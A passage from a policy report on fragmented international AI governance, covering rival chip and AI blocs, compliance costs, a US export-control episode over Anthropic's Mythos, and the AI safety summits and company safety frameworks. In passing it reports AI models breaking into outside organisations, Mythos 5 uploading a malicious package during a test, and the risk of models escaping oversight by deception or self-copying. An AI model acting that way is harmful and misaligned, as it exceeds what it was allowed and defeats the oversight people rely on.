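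None of this includes writing technical standards, so WAICO apparently cannot set them. Its members could still use it to agree on policies to promote elsewhere, most likely at the ITU, where China's influence seems strongest. WAICO could also shape what members buy. If it trains a ministry's engineers on Qwen and introduces them to Chinese suppliers, Qwen becomes the easy choice, even though no rule requires it. This is speculation for now, because in November China was still setting up the organisation.

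### Who belongs to which

ITIF counted 25 signatories of the Pax Silica declaration in August 2026, which matches the number of states known to have signed, excluding the EU. The WAICO column below lists the 20 of 38 founders that official statements and news reports name. Most of the other 18 are in Africa and Asia.

| Region | Pax Silica signatories | Named WAICO founders |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, India, Japan, **Kazakhstan**, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | Brunei, China, Indonesia, **Kazakhstan**, Laos, Pakistan, Vietnam |
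| Middle East | Israel, Qatar, UAE | Iran |
| Europe | Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Norway, Portugal, Sweden, United Kingdom; also the EU | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia |
| Americas | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay, United States | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Venezuela |
| Africa | None | Ethiopia, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |

The Chinese foreign ministry names five signatories besides China. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and says that ten African states signed. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) identifies one of the ten as Ethiopia. Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight states that joined at the end of July.

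Kazakhstan is the only confirmed member of both blocs. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on 26 June and the WAICO agreement 20 days later. Some lists also put Singapore in both, but it does not appear in reports of the signings.

The two groups share only one or two members, but this overstates how sharply countries are divided. Russia, Iran and Cuba are under American embargoes and could not have bought advanced American chips anyway. The African states do not appear to have turned down Pax Silica, since the United States built it mainly around countries with chips, minerals, money or shipping routes. Even if every EU member counts as part of Pax Silica, more than 100 of the UN's 193 members have joined neither group.

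### Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates

Indonesia belongs to WAICO but not to Pax Silica. Its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed for Indonesia in Shanghai. A year earlier, in a joint trade statement with the United States, Indonesia had promised to cooperate on export controls and to let companies send personal data to the US.

Indonesian companies buy from both sides. In November 2024 the telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo launched Sahabat-AI, a family of models for Indonesian languages, and built the first versions on open-weight models from Meta and Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat had also bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, where the planned customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai company. The deal was apparently legal at the time, but the new American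 rule covers deals like it, because 2,300 Blackwells provide more than three times the computing power that triggers the licence requirement.

Indonesian law follows neither supplier. Its 2022 data protection law borrows heavily from the GDPR, and its 2023 circular on AI ethics is voluntary. Indonesia has no equivalent of China's registration test for chatbots, but it controls content. In January 2026 it temporarily blocked Grok over the sexualised images, without waiting for the United States or the EU to act.

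The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026 and later signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The UAE Embassy in Washington lists G42 among the companies in its delegation to the June summit. G42 had broken with Chinese hardware two years earlier, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The United States has since relaxed its chip curbs for the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline displayed beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If so, the UAE gained this relaxation through military help rather than through its membership of Pax Silica.

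The Emiratis have also tried to influence the conditions they work under. According to Middle East AI News, they proposed a system that would let Pax Silica members verify where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The UAE has good reason to make such checks easy, because it wants many more chips.

Yet the UAE did not give up Chinese models. In September 2025 G42 and a state university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. Neither the UAE's voluntary AI charter of 2024 nor anything the country has signed with the United States prevents it from using Chinese models. The UAE already regulated AI lightly before the AI Opportunity Statement, so the statement probably changed little.

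A country that later joined Pax Silica built on a Chinese model, and companies in a country that later joined WAICO built on American ones. Both projects came before the memberships, so they cannot show whether joining changes what a country buys, but they indicate that companies in both countries cared little about keeping to one side when they could download a model for free.

### Two blocs, or two suppliers

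AI laws do not fit a split into two blocs, in which members would buy from their own side and copy its rules. Brazil and Vietnam both joined WAICO, but Brazil's bill and Vietnam's law borrow their risk categories from the EU. Pax Silica includes both the EU, which has the strictest AI law of any signatory, and the United States, which has complained about EU rules for much of the past two years.

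Membership does not reliably bring better treatment either. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, but 11 months later the United States put it on the list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips, alongside the WAICO founders Indonesia and Brazil. American officials evidently cared more about where chips might end up than about who had signed the Pax Silica declaration.

The case for a split is much stronger for chips than for models. American law keeps the best chips from Chinese companies and increasingly restricts whom data centres in other countries may serve. The exports programme excludes Chinese companies and models from its packages. WAICO has no comparable rule against American products, and its members would lose a great deal if it adopted one.

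This could change if the United States began refusing chips to countries because they use Chinese models, as GPPi fears it might. Indonesia would then have to choose between US chips and Chinese models. Its membership of WAICO does not force that choice, nor would joining Pax Silica.

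## What rival rulesets cost and when they conflict

Most companies that work in several countries never have to choose between blocs. Their usual problem is paperwork, and occasionally two governments give them orders that cannot both be carried out. Fragmentation is the division of AI governance into rulesets that differ, duplicate one another or conflict:

- Rules differ when they ask for different things but one company can easily satisfy them all. The EU requires a hidden mark in a chatbot's text and California does not, so a company can simply mark all its text.
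- Rules duplicate one another when a company has to repeat much the same work for each authority.
- Rules conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking another, however much it spends.

The last definition assumes that a company wants to stay in both markets, since it could avoid almost any conflict by leaving one.

### Incident reports, safety tests and forbidden answers

Suppose that in February 2027 an AI agent made by Acme, the imaginary American developer, shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. Acme could owe reports to the EU's AI Office, New York and California, each with a different deadline. It can meet all three by working to the shortest. But each authority has its own definitions and will want its own form, so Acme's engineers may have to write the same account three times in the week when they should be fixing the agent. These requirements duplicate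 work, but they would conflict if American officials decided that a detailed account of the failure was controlled technology, which Acme could not send to Brussels without a licence.

After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations in summer 2026, both companies voluntarily gave an account of what went wrong. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found their documents insufficient and sent its own questions about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. The companies had to go over the same events again, but the Office presumably learned something new.

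Different agencies also run separate safety tests on the same model. Britain's AI testing institute was among the first outside the United States to test Anthropic's original Mythos. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If two agencies run the same hacking test on the same version, the second test adds little. But a second team that tries different attacks may find what the first one missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

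However, agencies often test different versions of a model. ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, and reportedly neither did the British institute, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the European Commission has said which configuration ENISA is testing, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A model with different safeguards can give different results, so the agencies would struggle to combine their findings.

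Most examples of outright conflict between content rules are hypothetical, even though these rules look like the most likely source of it. China would not register a chatbot that accurately described the killings around Tiananmen Square, but no EU law requires a chatbot to describe them. Even if one did, a company could give different answers in China and the EU. It would be unable to obey both laws only if one government banned an answer worldwide and another required it.

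Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a company whose AI agents use its accounts and data across borders cannot meet all of its European, American and Chinese duties at once. The company may be able to avoid some of these conflicts by running separate agents with separate data in each jurisdiction, but maintaining three systems would be expensive.

### A European request and an American export control

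Binding rules came closest to a real conflict in the summer of 2026. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos for defensive work. The Commission did not want to depend on the company's goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

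On 12 June, however, the American export controls on Mythos and Fable took effect. They applied to all foreigners, including every official at ENISA, so Anthropic was no longer free to deliver what it had offered. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* (2026) reports that ENISA had already arranged a meeting with the company and that EU officials also had to raise the matter with the White House. On 1 July, the day after the controls ended, the Commission said that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

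The American controls ended on 30 June, 33 days before the Commission's powers began on 2 August, so the two governments avoided a direct conflict. If the Commission had been able to formally demand the model while the controls were in force, Anthropic would have risked a European fine for refusing and American penalties for complying. The Commerce Department could have resolved that conflict by granting a licence.

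The United States does not seem to have been targeting Europe. An official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Commerce Department imposed the controls because of the reported flaw in the safeguards, and only after Anthropic had declined to pause the release. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* interprets the affair as a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool, and notes that Americans lost access to the models too. This interpretation is persuasive, and it means allies can come close to giving a company contradictory orders without intending to.

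The controls also explain only part of ENISA's wait, because they lasted 18 days and the agency waited more than three months after Anthropic agreed in principle. Techzine attributes much of the delay to bargaining over the kind of access ENISA would get. OpenAI, by contrast, gave the agency GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it. But Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations after the controls ended, so American policy may have slowed the talks for longer than 18 days.

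### How repeated costs add up

Conflicts between rulesets are rare, and duplicated compliance work probably costs companies much more. A hypothetical small Danish company sells hiring software and has €5 million in annual revenue. To enter any market, it must spend €200,000 on compliance. Of this, €150,000 goes to work that every country wants, such as testing the software for bias, and €50,000 goes to local work, such as translation and legal advice. Entering *n* markets costs €200,000 × *n* if each country insists on its own tests, but €150,000 + €50,000 × *n* if they all accept the same ones.

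| Markets | Every country repeats the tests | All countries accept the same tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| 3 | €600,000 | €300,000 |
| 10 | €2 million | €650,000 |

The Danish company spends 12% of a year's revenue to cover three markets and repeated tests. Acme would spend 0.003% of its €20 billion in sales on the same work. In practice Acme's products would need more testing, but not thousands of times more.

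Compliance costs also affect which products people can buy. If the Danish company expects to earn €120,000 in Brazil before compliance costs, it will enter the market if compliance costs €50,000 but not if it costs €200,000. If it stays out, Brazilian employers have one fewer product to choose from and Acme has one fewer competitor. Acme might raise its prices because of the weaker competition. Its own compliance cost gives it little reason to do so, since that cost does not rise with each sale.

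The WTO's report *Trading with Intelligence* likewise warns that fragmented AI rules may hurt small businesses' trade most, according to eTrade for all's *New report examines how artificial intelligence may shape future of international trade*. Fritz and Giardini, who oversee Digital Policy Alert, counted more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in a single year. They find that governments agree on principles but differ on details, and they expect these differences to drive some companies out of whole markets. The Commission's estimate of how much its original AI proposal would add to development costs is of limited help here because it covers only one law, and the cost of fragmentation is what each additional law adds.

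### What economists have estimated

Larger estimates exist for rules on sending data abroad, which AI services often need to do. For OECD's *Economic implications of data regulation*, researchers questioned businesses, estimated from trade statistics how data rules affect trade, and put the results into the WTO's simulation of the world economy. They compared several possible futures:

| Rules on data flows | Change in world GDP |
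|---|---|
| Full fragmentation | −4.5% |
| Separate rules for rival geopolitical blocs | A loss of more than 1% |
| No regulation anywhere | A loss of nearly 1% |
| Open flows with safeguards everywhere | +1.77% |

In this model, abolishing the rules makes the world poorer because the harm from people losing trust in foreign services outweighs the savings on compliance. A split into blocs does much less damage than full fragmentation, partly because the rules are already divided in the OECD's baseline.

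None of these figures is an estimate for AI rules. A ban on sending medical records abroad can make a foreign service impossible, whereas a second risk report only makes it more expensive. The OECD's *Economies risk missing out on AI-driven growth as services trade reforms stall* (2026) estimates that comprehensive reform of services trade could cut trade costs by about $1.6 trillion a year, but that total includes barriers that have nothing to do with AI.

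The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* treats cooperation against fragmented digital rules as a condition for broadly shared gains from AI, according to WITA, a trade association in Washington. But the report's scenarios, as eTrade for all describes them, differ in how far poorer countries catch up in technology and policy, not in whether AI rules are compatible. The projected 34 to 37% rise in trade by 2040 therefore cannot be used to estimate the cost of rival rules.

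Sisto and van der Marel (2025), in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, identified 537 provisions relevant to AI in 137 trade agreements and examined whether agreements with more of these provisions were associated with more trade in AI-intensive industries. Binding provisions were associated with about 13% more trade in those industries, and non-binding provisions with about 12%. The non-binding provisions had the clearest effect on data flows and on newer subjects such as standards and interoperability.

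This is encouraging for governments that cannot agree on binding rules. But the agreements date from 2000 to 2022, before most countries had any AI law, and many of the provisions concern matters such as customs duties on digital goods. The statistical model accounts for lasting differences between pairs of countries and for trends in their trade, but governments that expect to trade more in technology may still be more likely to write such clauses.

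Identical rules can also hurt trade. CFI.co's *OECD* (2016), an article on services in general, reports that similar rules save companies from complying twice, but that harmonisation discourages trade once restrictions pass a certain level. For example, if two countries adopt the same ban, companies no longer face two sets of rules, but they also can't trade in whatever is banned.

### The division of AI research

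Scientists in different countries can also start working together less, which would make it harder for governments to agree on how to test a model. A network analysis by Gallo and colleagues found American and Chinese researchers working together less than expected. Paper counts alone don't show how close a research relationship is. In 2021, France wrote 198 joint AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but papers with France made up about 5% of Italy's international collaborations and almost 15% of Tunisia's. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared the real network with random versions in which each country kept roughly its real number of partners and joint papers. They counted a tie as significant if it was at least two standard deviations stronger than in the random versions.

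From 2017 to 2021, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two had no significant tie with each other and cited each other's papers less than expected.

Other countries have not simply taken sides. Among the 30 countries that publish the most research, scientists in Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while those in India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse. Canada, Japan and Israel were among the countries whose scientists moved closer to both. India, Singapore and South Korea have since joined the US-led Pax Silica, so their scientists' shift towards China did not predict their governments' choices.

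Gallo and colleagues suggest that countries with ties to both sides could reduce the risk of fragmented regulation. The suggestion is reasonable, but they measured papers and citations and did not test whether either affects regulation. The split in research began about two decades before any AI laws existed, so those laws cannot have caused most of it.

### The cost to safety

Unnecessary audits waste money but don't make AI more dangerous, so fragmentation does more harm when it moves risky work out of a regulator's reach. Faveri and colleagues call one form of this "regulatory venue shopping", in which companies operating across borders pick the most convenient rules. A company that sells in Europe cannot avoid the EU's AI Act this way, but it could build a dangerous model in a country with lax rules and let only its own staff there use it. Frontier developers have had little reason to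 relocate so far, since most already work in the United States or China.

Users can move more easily than developers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the American restrictions of June 2026 reportedly helped AI development elsewhere, especially in Asia, and that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. A foreign customer who switched to one would be using a model that American officials can't test in advance or withdraw. The restrictions were so brief that they more likely sped up companies' and governments' existing plans than created new ones.

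Regulators may also fail to warn one another. Suppose American testers discover that a model can disable a common type of power-station software. If they classify the result, European officials may let their power companies use the same model. The Americans might have a good reason for secrecy, because attackers could learn from a detailed warning. A warning without details is safer to share, but the Europeans would have to trust the Americans enough to act on it.

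The delay over Mythos harmed safety in this way, though nobody can say by how much. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools. ENISA was then unable to test one all summer. In September, just as the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a misconfigured test. With earlier access, ENISA could have looked for this behaviour, though it might not have found it.

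### The case for different rules

Some analysts think governments should stop treating fragmentation as a failure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that global AI governance may take a long time to arrive, and that useful rules will develop where people use the technology, such as in banks' credit decisions, drug laboratories and city governments. This is a good argument for fitting rules to each use, since banks and laboratories have different problems, but it less clearly supports different rules in each country, because banks in Paris and São Paulo share many problems.

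A better reason for countries to have different AI rules is that nobody yet knows which rules work. For example, the amount of computing power that triggers extra duties for a model in the EU is a tenth of the amount in California and South Korea. In a few years, officials could check whether the lower threshold had caught dangerous models that the higher one missed, or had mainly produced paperwork. They couldn't make that comparison if every country used the same threshold.

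Having different rulesets also makes it less likely that every government will make the same mistake. If all governments adopted the American tests, which concentrate on hacking, a model that evaded human control could pass everywhere. A global agency might be slow to correct such an error, because dozens of members would have to agree. A badly designed agency could be worse than none if it discouraged governments from trying other approaches.

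But experiments with different rules are useful only if somebody compares the results, and much of the American framework is secret. The countries running an experiment also do not bear all of its risks. Poor Danish rules for hiring software would mostly hurt job applicants in Denmark, but a country with poor rules for a model that can attack computer networks could put people anywhere at risk. The case for variety is therefore much stronger for everyday uses than for the most dangerous models. Even for those models, different tests are more useful than different paperwork. Two teams looking for different dangers may learn more than one, whereas three forms from Acme about the same hospital incident add no new information.

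### Making different rules work together

Interoperability between rulesets means that compliance work done under one counts under another, even though the rules differ. Faveri and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any intentional overlap and consistency between rules. They distinguish it from technical interoperability, which means that computer systems can work together. For example, a shared protocol for AI agents provides technical interoperability, but it does not make a French regulator accept a report prepared under California's rules.

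The easiest remedy is a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework with those of another. For Acme, one row might show that its tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks are relevant both to the report it sends the EU's AI Office and to the summary California makes it publish. Another row would show that the EU wants tests for large-scale manipulation, which California's law does not mention. Any law firm could draw up a crosswalk without a government's permission. But a crosswalk has no legal force of its own, so a regulator can still reject work done for another framework.

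Shared standards save more because companies can build one process from the start, but governments must agree on what the standard is for. That is why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company the presumption of conformity in the EU. Governments that disagree about the purpose of a rule can still share its technical parts. For example, China and the EU could use the same format for hidden labels while disagreeing about what a chatbot may say.

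Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each side accepts the other's tests or certificates. The rules can stay different, since an American laboratory could certify that a product meets European requirements. This requires much trust, because each government relies on inspectors it does not control. The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 that covered inspections of medicine factories, but they did not begin relying on each other's inspections until 2017.

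AI makes mutual recognition harder. A certificate for one version of a model may be out of date when the developer releases the next, and regulators have not settled what result counts as safe. The EU could hardly accept an American test whose contents are classified. For now, mutual recognition is more realistic for narrow tests with a clear result, such as checking whether a picture's hidden label survives cropping.

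In joint testing, two authorities examine a model together, so the developer has to arrange access only once. This could prevent much of the duplication around models like Mythos, but it requires the most trust because each side sees what the model can do and how the other looks for weaknesses. The Commission and ENISA are preparing a plan for access to advanced models, and the accompanying secure testing platform is due by the end of 2026. A European platform could spare a developer separate negotiations with European agencies, but American officials would still have to decide whether to allow their most sensitive tests on it.

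Cai proposes a "managed contest", in which the powers keep competing but maintain a few common safeguards and make their frameworks interoperable. This seems more achievable for forms and labels than for tests. The United States and China could agree on what an incident report should contain without showing each other their models. Joint tests of models' hacking ability would require each country to reveal methods the other might use against it.

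## The Bletchley Declaration and the summits that followed

Governments have looked for common safeguards mainly through a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and the EU all agreed to the first declaration, which was mostly about the dangers of frontier AI. Three times as many countries endorsed the declaration from the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, but its text no longer included the words "risk" and "safety".

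### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration include the United States, China, Japan, India and six EU members, along with developing countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Russia is not among them. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, says frontier AI could cause harm if somebody deliberately misused a model or if a model acted against its developers' intentions. The signatory governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they thought frontier models could make disinformation worse. They accepted that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration covers familiar problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content in a single paragraph.

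The governments resolved to:

- identify the risks they share and build up scientific evidence about them;
- write their own risk-based policies, with tests for models and more expertise in government;
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- keep the discussion going and meet again in 2024.

The only promise in the Bletchley Declaration with a date is the one to meet again. An outsider would struggle to show that a government had broken any of the other promises, since a single workshop might count as supporting research. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times, including at the most important point, where the governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

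The Declaration provides for no inspectors or penalties, and it sets no limit on what a model may be able to do and no deadline for national policies. The governments only encouraged companies to be open about how they plan to measure and control dangerous capabilities.

The summits have also not addressed the weapons and command systems that would be at the centre of an AI arms race. According to a note attached to the 2025 Paris statement, in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the statement covers only civil uses of AI, as at previous summits.

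A smaller group of governments, without China, made a more demanding arrangement at Bletchley. Four leading developers agreed to let officials test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British testing institute that access by late April 2024.

### Thresholds and company promises in Seoul

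South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The signatories of the ministers' statement were the same as at Bletchley, except that Mexico and New Zealand joined and Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign.

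China signed neither text, although its representatives attended and joined the safety discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). China may have disliked the leaders' promise to promote "democratic values", but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the phrase is not in the ministers' statement.

The ministers were more specific about the dangers than the governments at Bletchley. They described two capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might give real help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

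The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. This was the closest the summits have come to setting a limit on AI, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

Companies made firmer promises than governments. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. According to AGORA's database copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company promised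 "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so.

This is a strong promise, but each company chooses its own thresholds. It should take advice from its home government "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the thresholds it sets. A company could keep the promise by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

### Paris and New Delhi

France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. Fifty-eight countries, this time including China, signed the statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. EU governments had approved the text on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) labels the statement an "NBI", short for non-binding instrument.

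The statement, as published on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, is mainly about access to AI, open models, jobs, energy and market concentration. Its signatories launched a platform to support AI in the public interest and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. In the only paragraph on safety, which is three sentences long, they praise the earlier summits, note the companies' commitments and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". They do not mention weapons or loss of control.

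The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, Business Standard (2025) reported. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Vance also warned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes that use AI for surveillance and military power. British officials, by contrast, thought the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

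The EU was also changing its emphasis. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the summit to announce a plan to raise €200 billion for investment in AI. Zhang Guoqing, a Chinese vice-premier, offered to cooperate on security and share China's progress with other countries.

India held the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The article's headline paired the declaration with a "$200 billion boost". The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a slightly higher total of 91 countries and organisations. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration.

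The New Delhi Declaration covers skills, access to AI, trust, energy, science, computing resources and economic growth. Under trust, the signatories recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. They also welcome a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. This and the other initiatives are voluntary, and the signatories only "take note" of most of them.

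The main texts from the four summits compare as follows:

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 | 27 | 58 | 87 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses of the word "risk" | 17 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Main new promise | Joint scientific work on frontier risks | Proposals for severe-risk thresholds | A platform for public-interest AI | Voluntary sharing of tools and resources |

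The fall from 22 uses to one is too large to be an accident of drafting, even though counting a word is a crude measure and the texts differ in length.

### Why safety lost its place

Each host chose the subject of its own summit. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted developing countries to benefit from AI. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a newsletter article, describes the New Delhi meeting as a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards". "Theoretical" was a poor description, since four months later the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models over their hacking abilities.

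The larger membership also mattered, because most of the 87 countries in New Delhi have no frontier developer to regulate. Fiji's government, for example, gains little from a debate about when a Californian developer should stop training a model. It has a more immediate interest in cheap computing power and trained staff.

American policy changed as well. Joe Biden's administration signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. In New Delhi, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration there because it does not commit governments to anything they are unwilling to do and, unlike the Paris statement, does not support new UN bodies on AI.

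Britain's position is harder to explain, because it rejected the Paris statement partly for being weak on national security, then endorsed a text in New Delhi that is even weaker on that subject. It may have made both decisions partly to stay close to the United States, though British officials denied this in 2025.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that talk of an arms race reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". The timing supports only part of this. The Bletchley Declaration had no means of enforcement, even though governments wrote it when the American and Chinese positions on safety were unusually close. Rivalry and the change of government in Washington explain the loss of interest in safety better than they explain the lack of binding duties.

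Safety may regain some prominence at the next summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, the summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". One of its two priorities includes safe use, and the other is prosperity. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the programme. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

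### Whether companies kept their promises

Companies' promises are easier to check than governments' because the Seoul commitments required each company to publish a document by a fixed date. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

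*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that broke the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. Chinese developers have since made similar promises at home, called the AI Safety Commitments. METR's page refers to an article by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on how these mirror the Seoul commitments.

A published framework may still commit its developer to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest at 8%.

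These marks are low partly because the test is demanding. AI developers have not had decades of accidents to learn from, as airlines and nuclear operators have. A fairer comparison is with what other AI developers already do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. The best practices would earn 75% here, but the median score was 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

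The signatories of the Seoul commitments had agreed that outsiders or staff should be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Yet every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The signatories had also promised to explain changes to their frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification.

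Some companies also measure their risks relative to competitors. A developer's framework might let it release a dangerous model if a rival has already released a similar one, and the rival's framework may contain the same exception. Once one of them releases such a model, the other can follow without breaking its own rules, so a framework meant to prevent a race to the bottom could permit one.

The scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. Scoring each criterion also required some judgement, although Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores.

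*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they made between 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%. Those six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all published frameworks before or after signing in Seoul, compared with only six of the other 14 signatories.

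The Forum publishes guidance on writing frameworks, which may help its members comply. But the members are also among the richest and most closely watched companies in the industry and can afford large safety teams, so neither comparison shows how much the Forum contributes.

Some of these promises now have legal force, because the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both call for a framework. California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine could encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since they are less likely to violate a framework that commits them to little.

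### The science report and the safety institutes

Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what AI can do and what dangers it poses. The British minister responsible told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, one of the "Godfathers of AI", would lead the work. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, where ministers asked for the final version before the Paris summit. The final version met that deadline, appearing in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026.

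The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments with very different laws support it. Officials in Brussels and Beijing can cite the same finding about biological weapons and disagree about what to do. This common evidence is useful, but it is hard to name a rule that the United States, the EU or China adopted because of the report.

The British government also launched what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models. The United States announced its own institute the same week. The ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul said they wanted a network of such bodies. They planned to share information about models "as appropriate", monitor safety incidents and create tests together. The network, which does not include China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

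For the network's first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The main purpose was to learn whether different institutes would get the same results from the same test, because they could not rely on each other's work otherwise.

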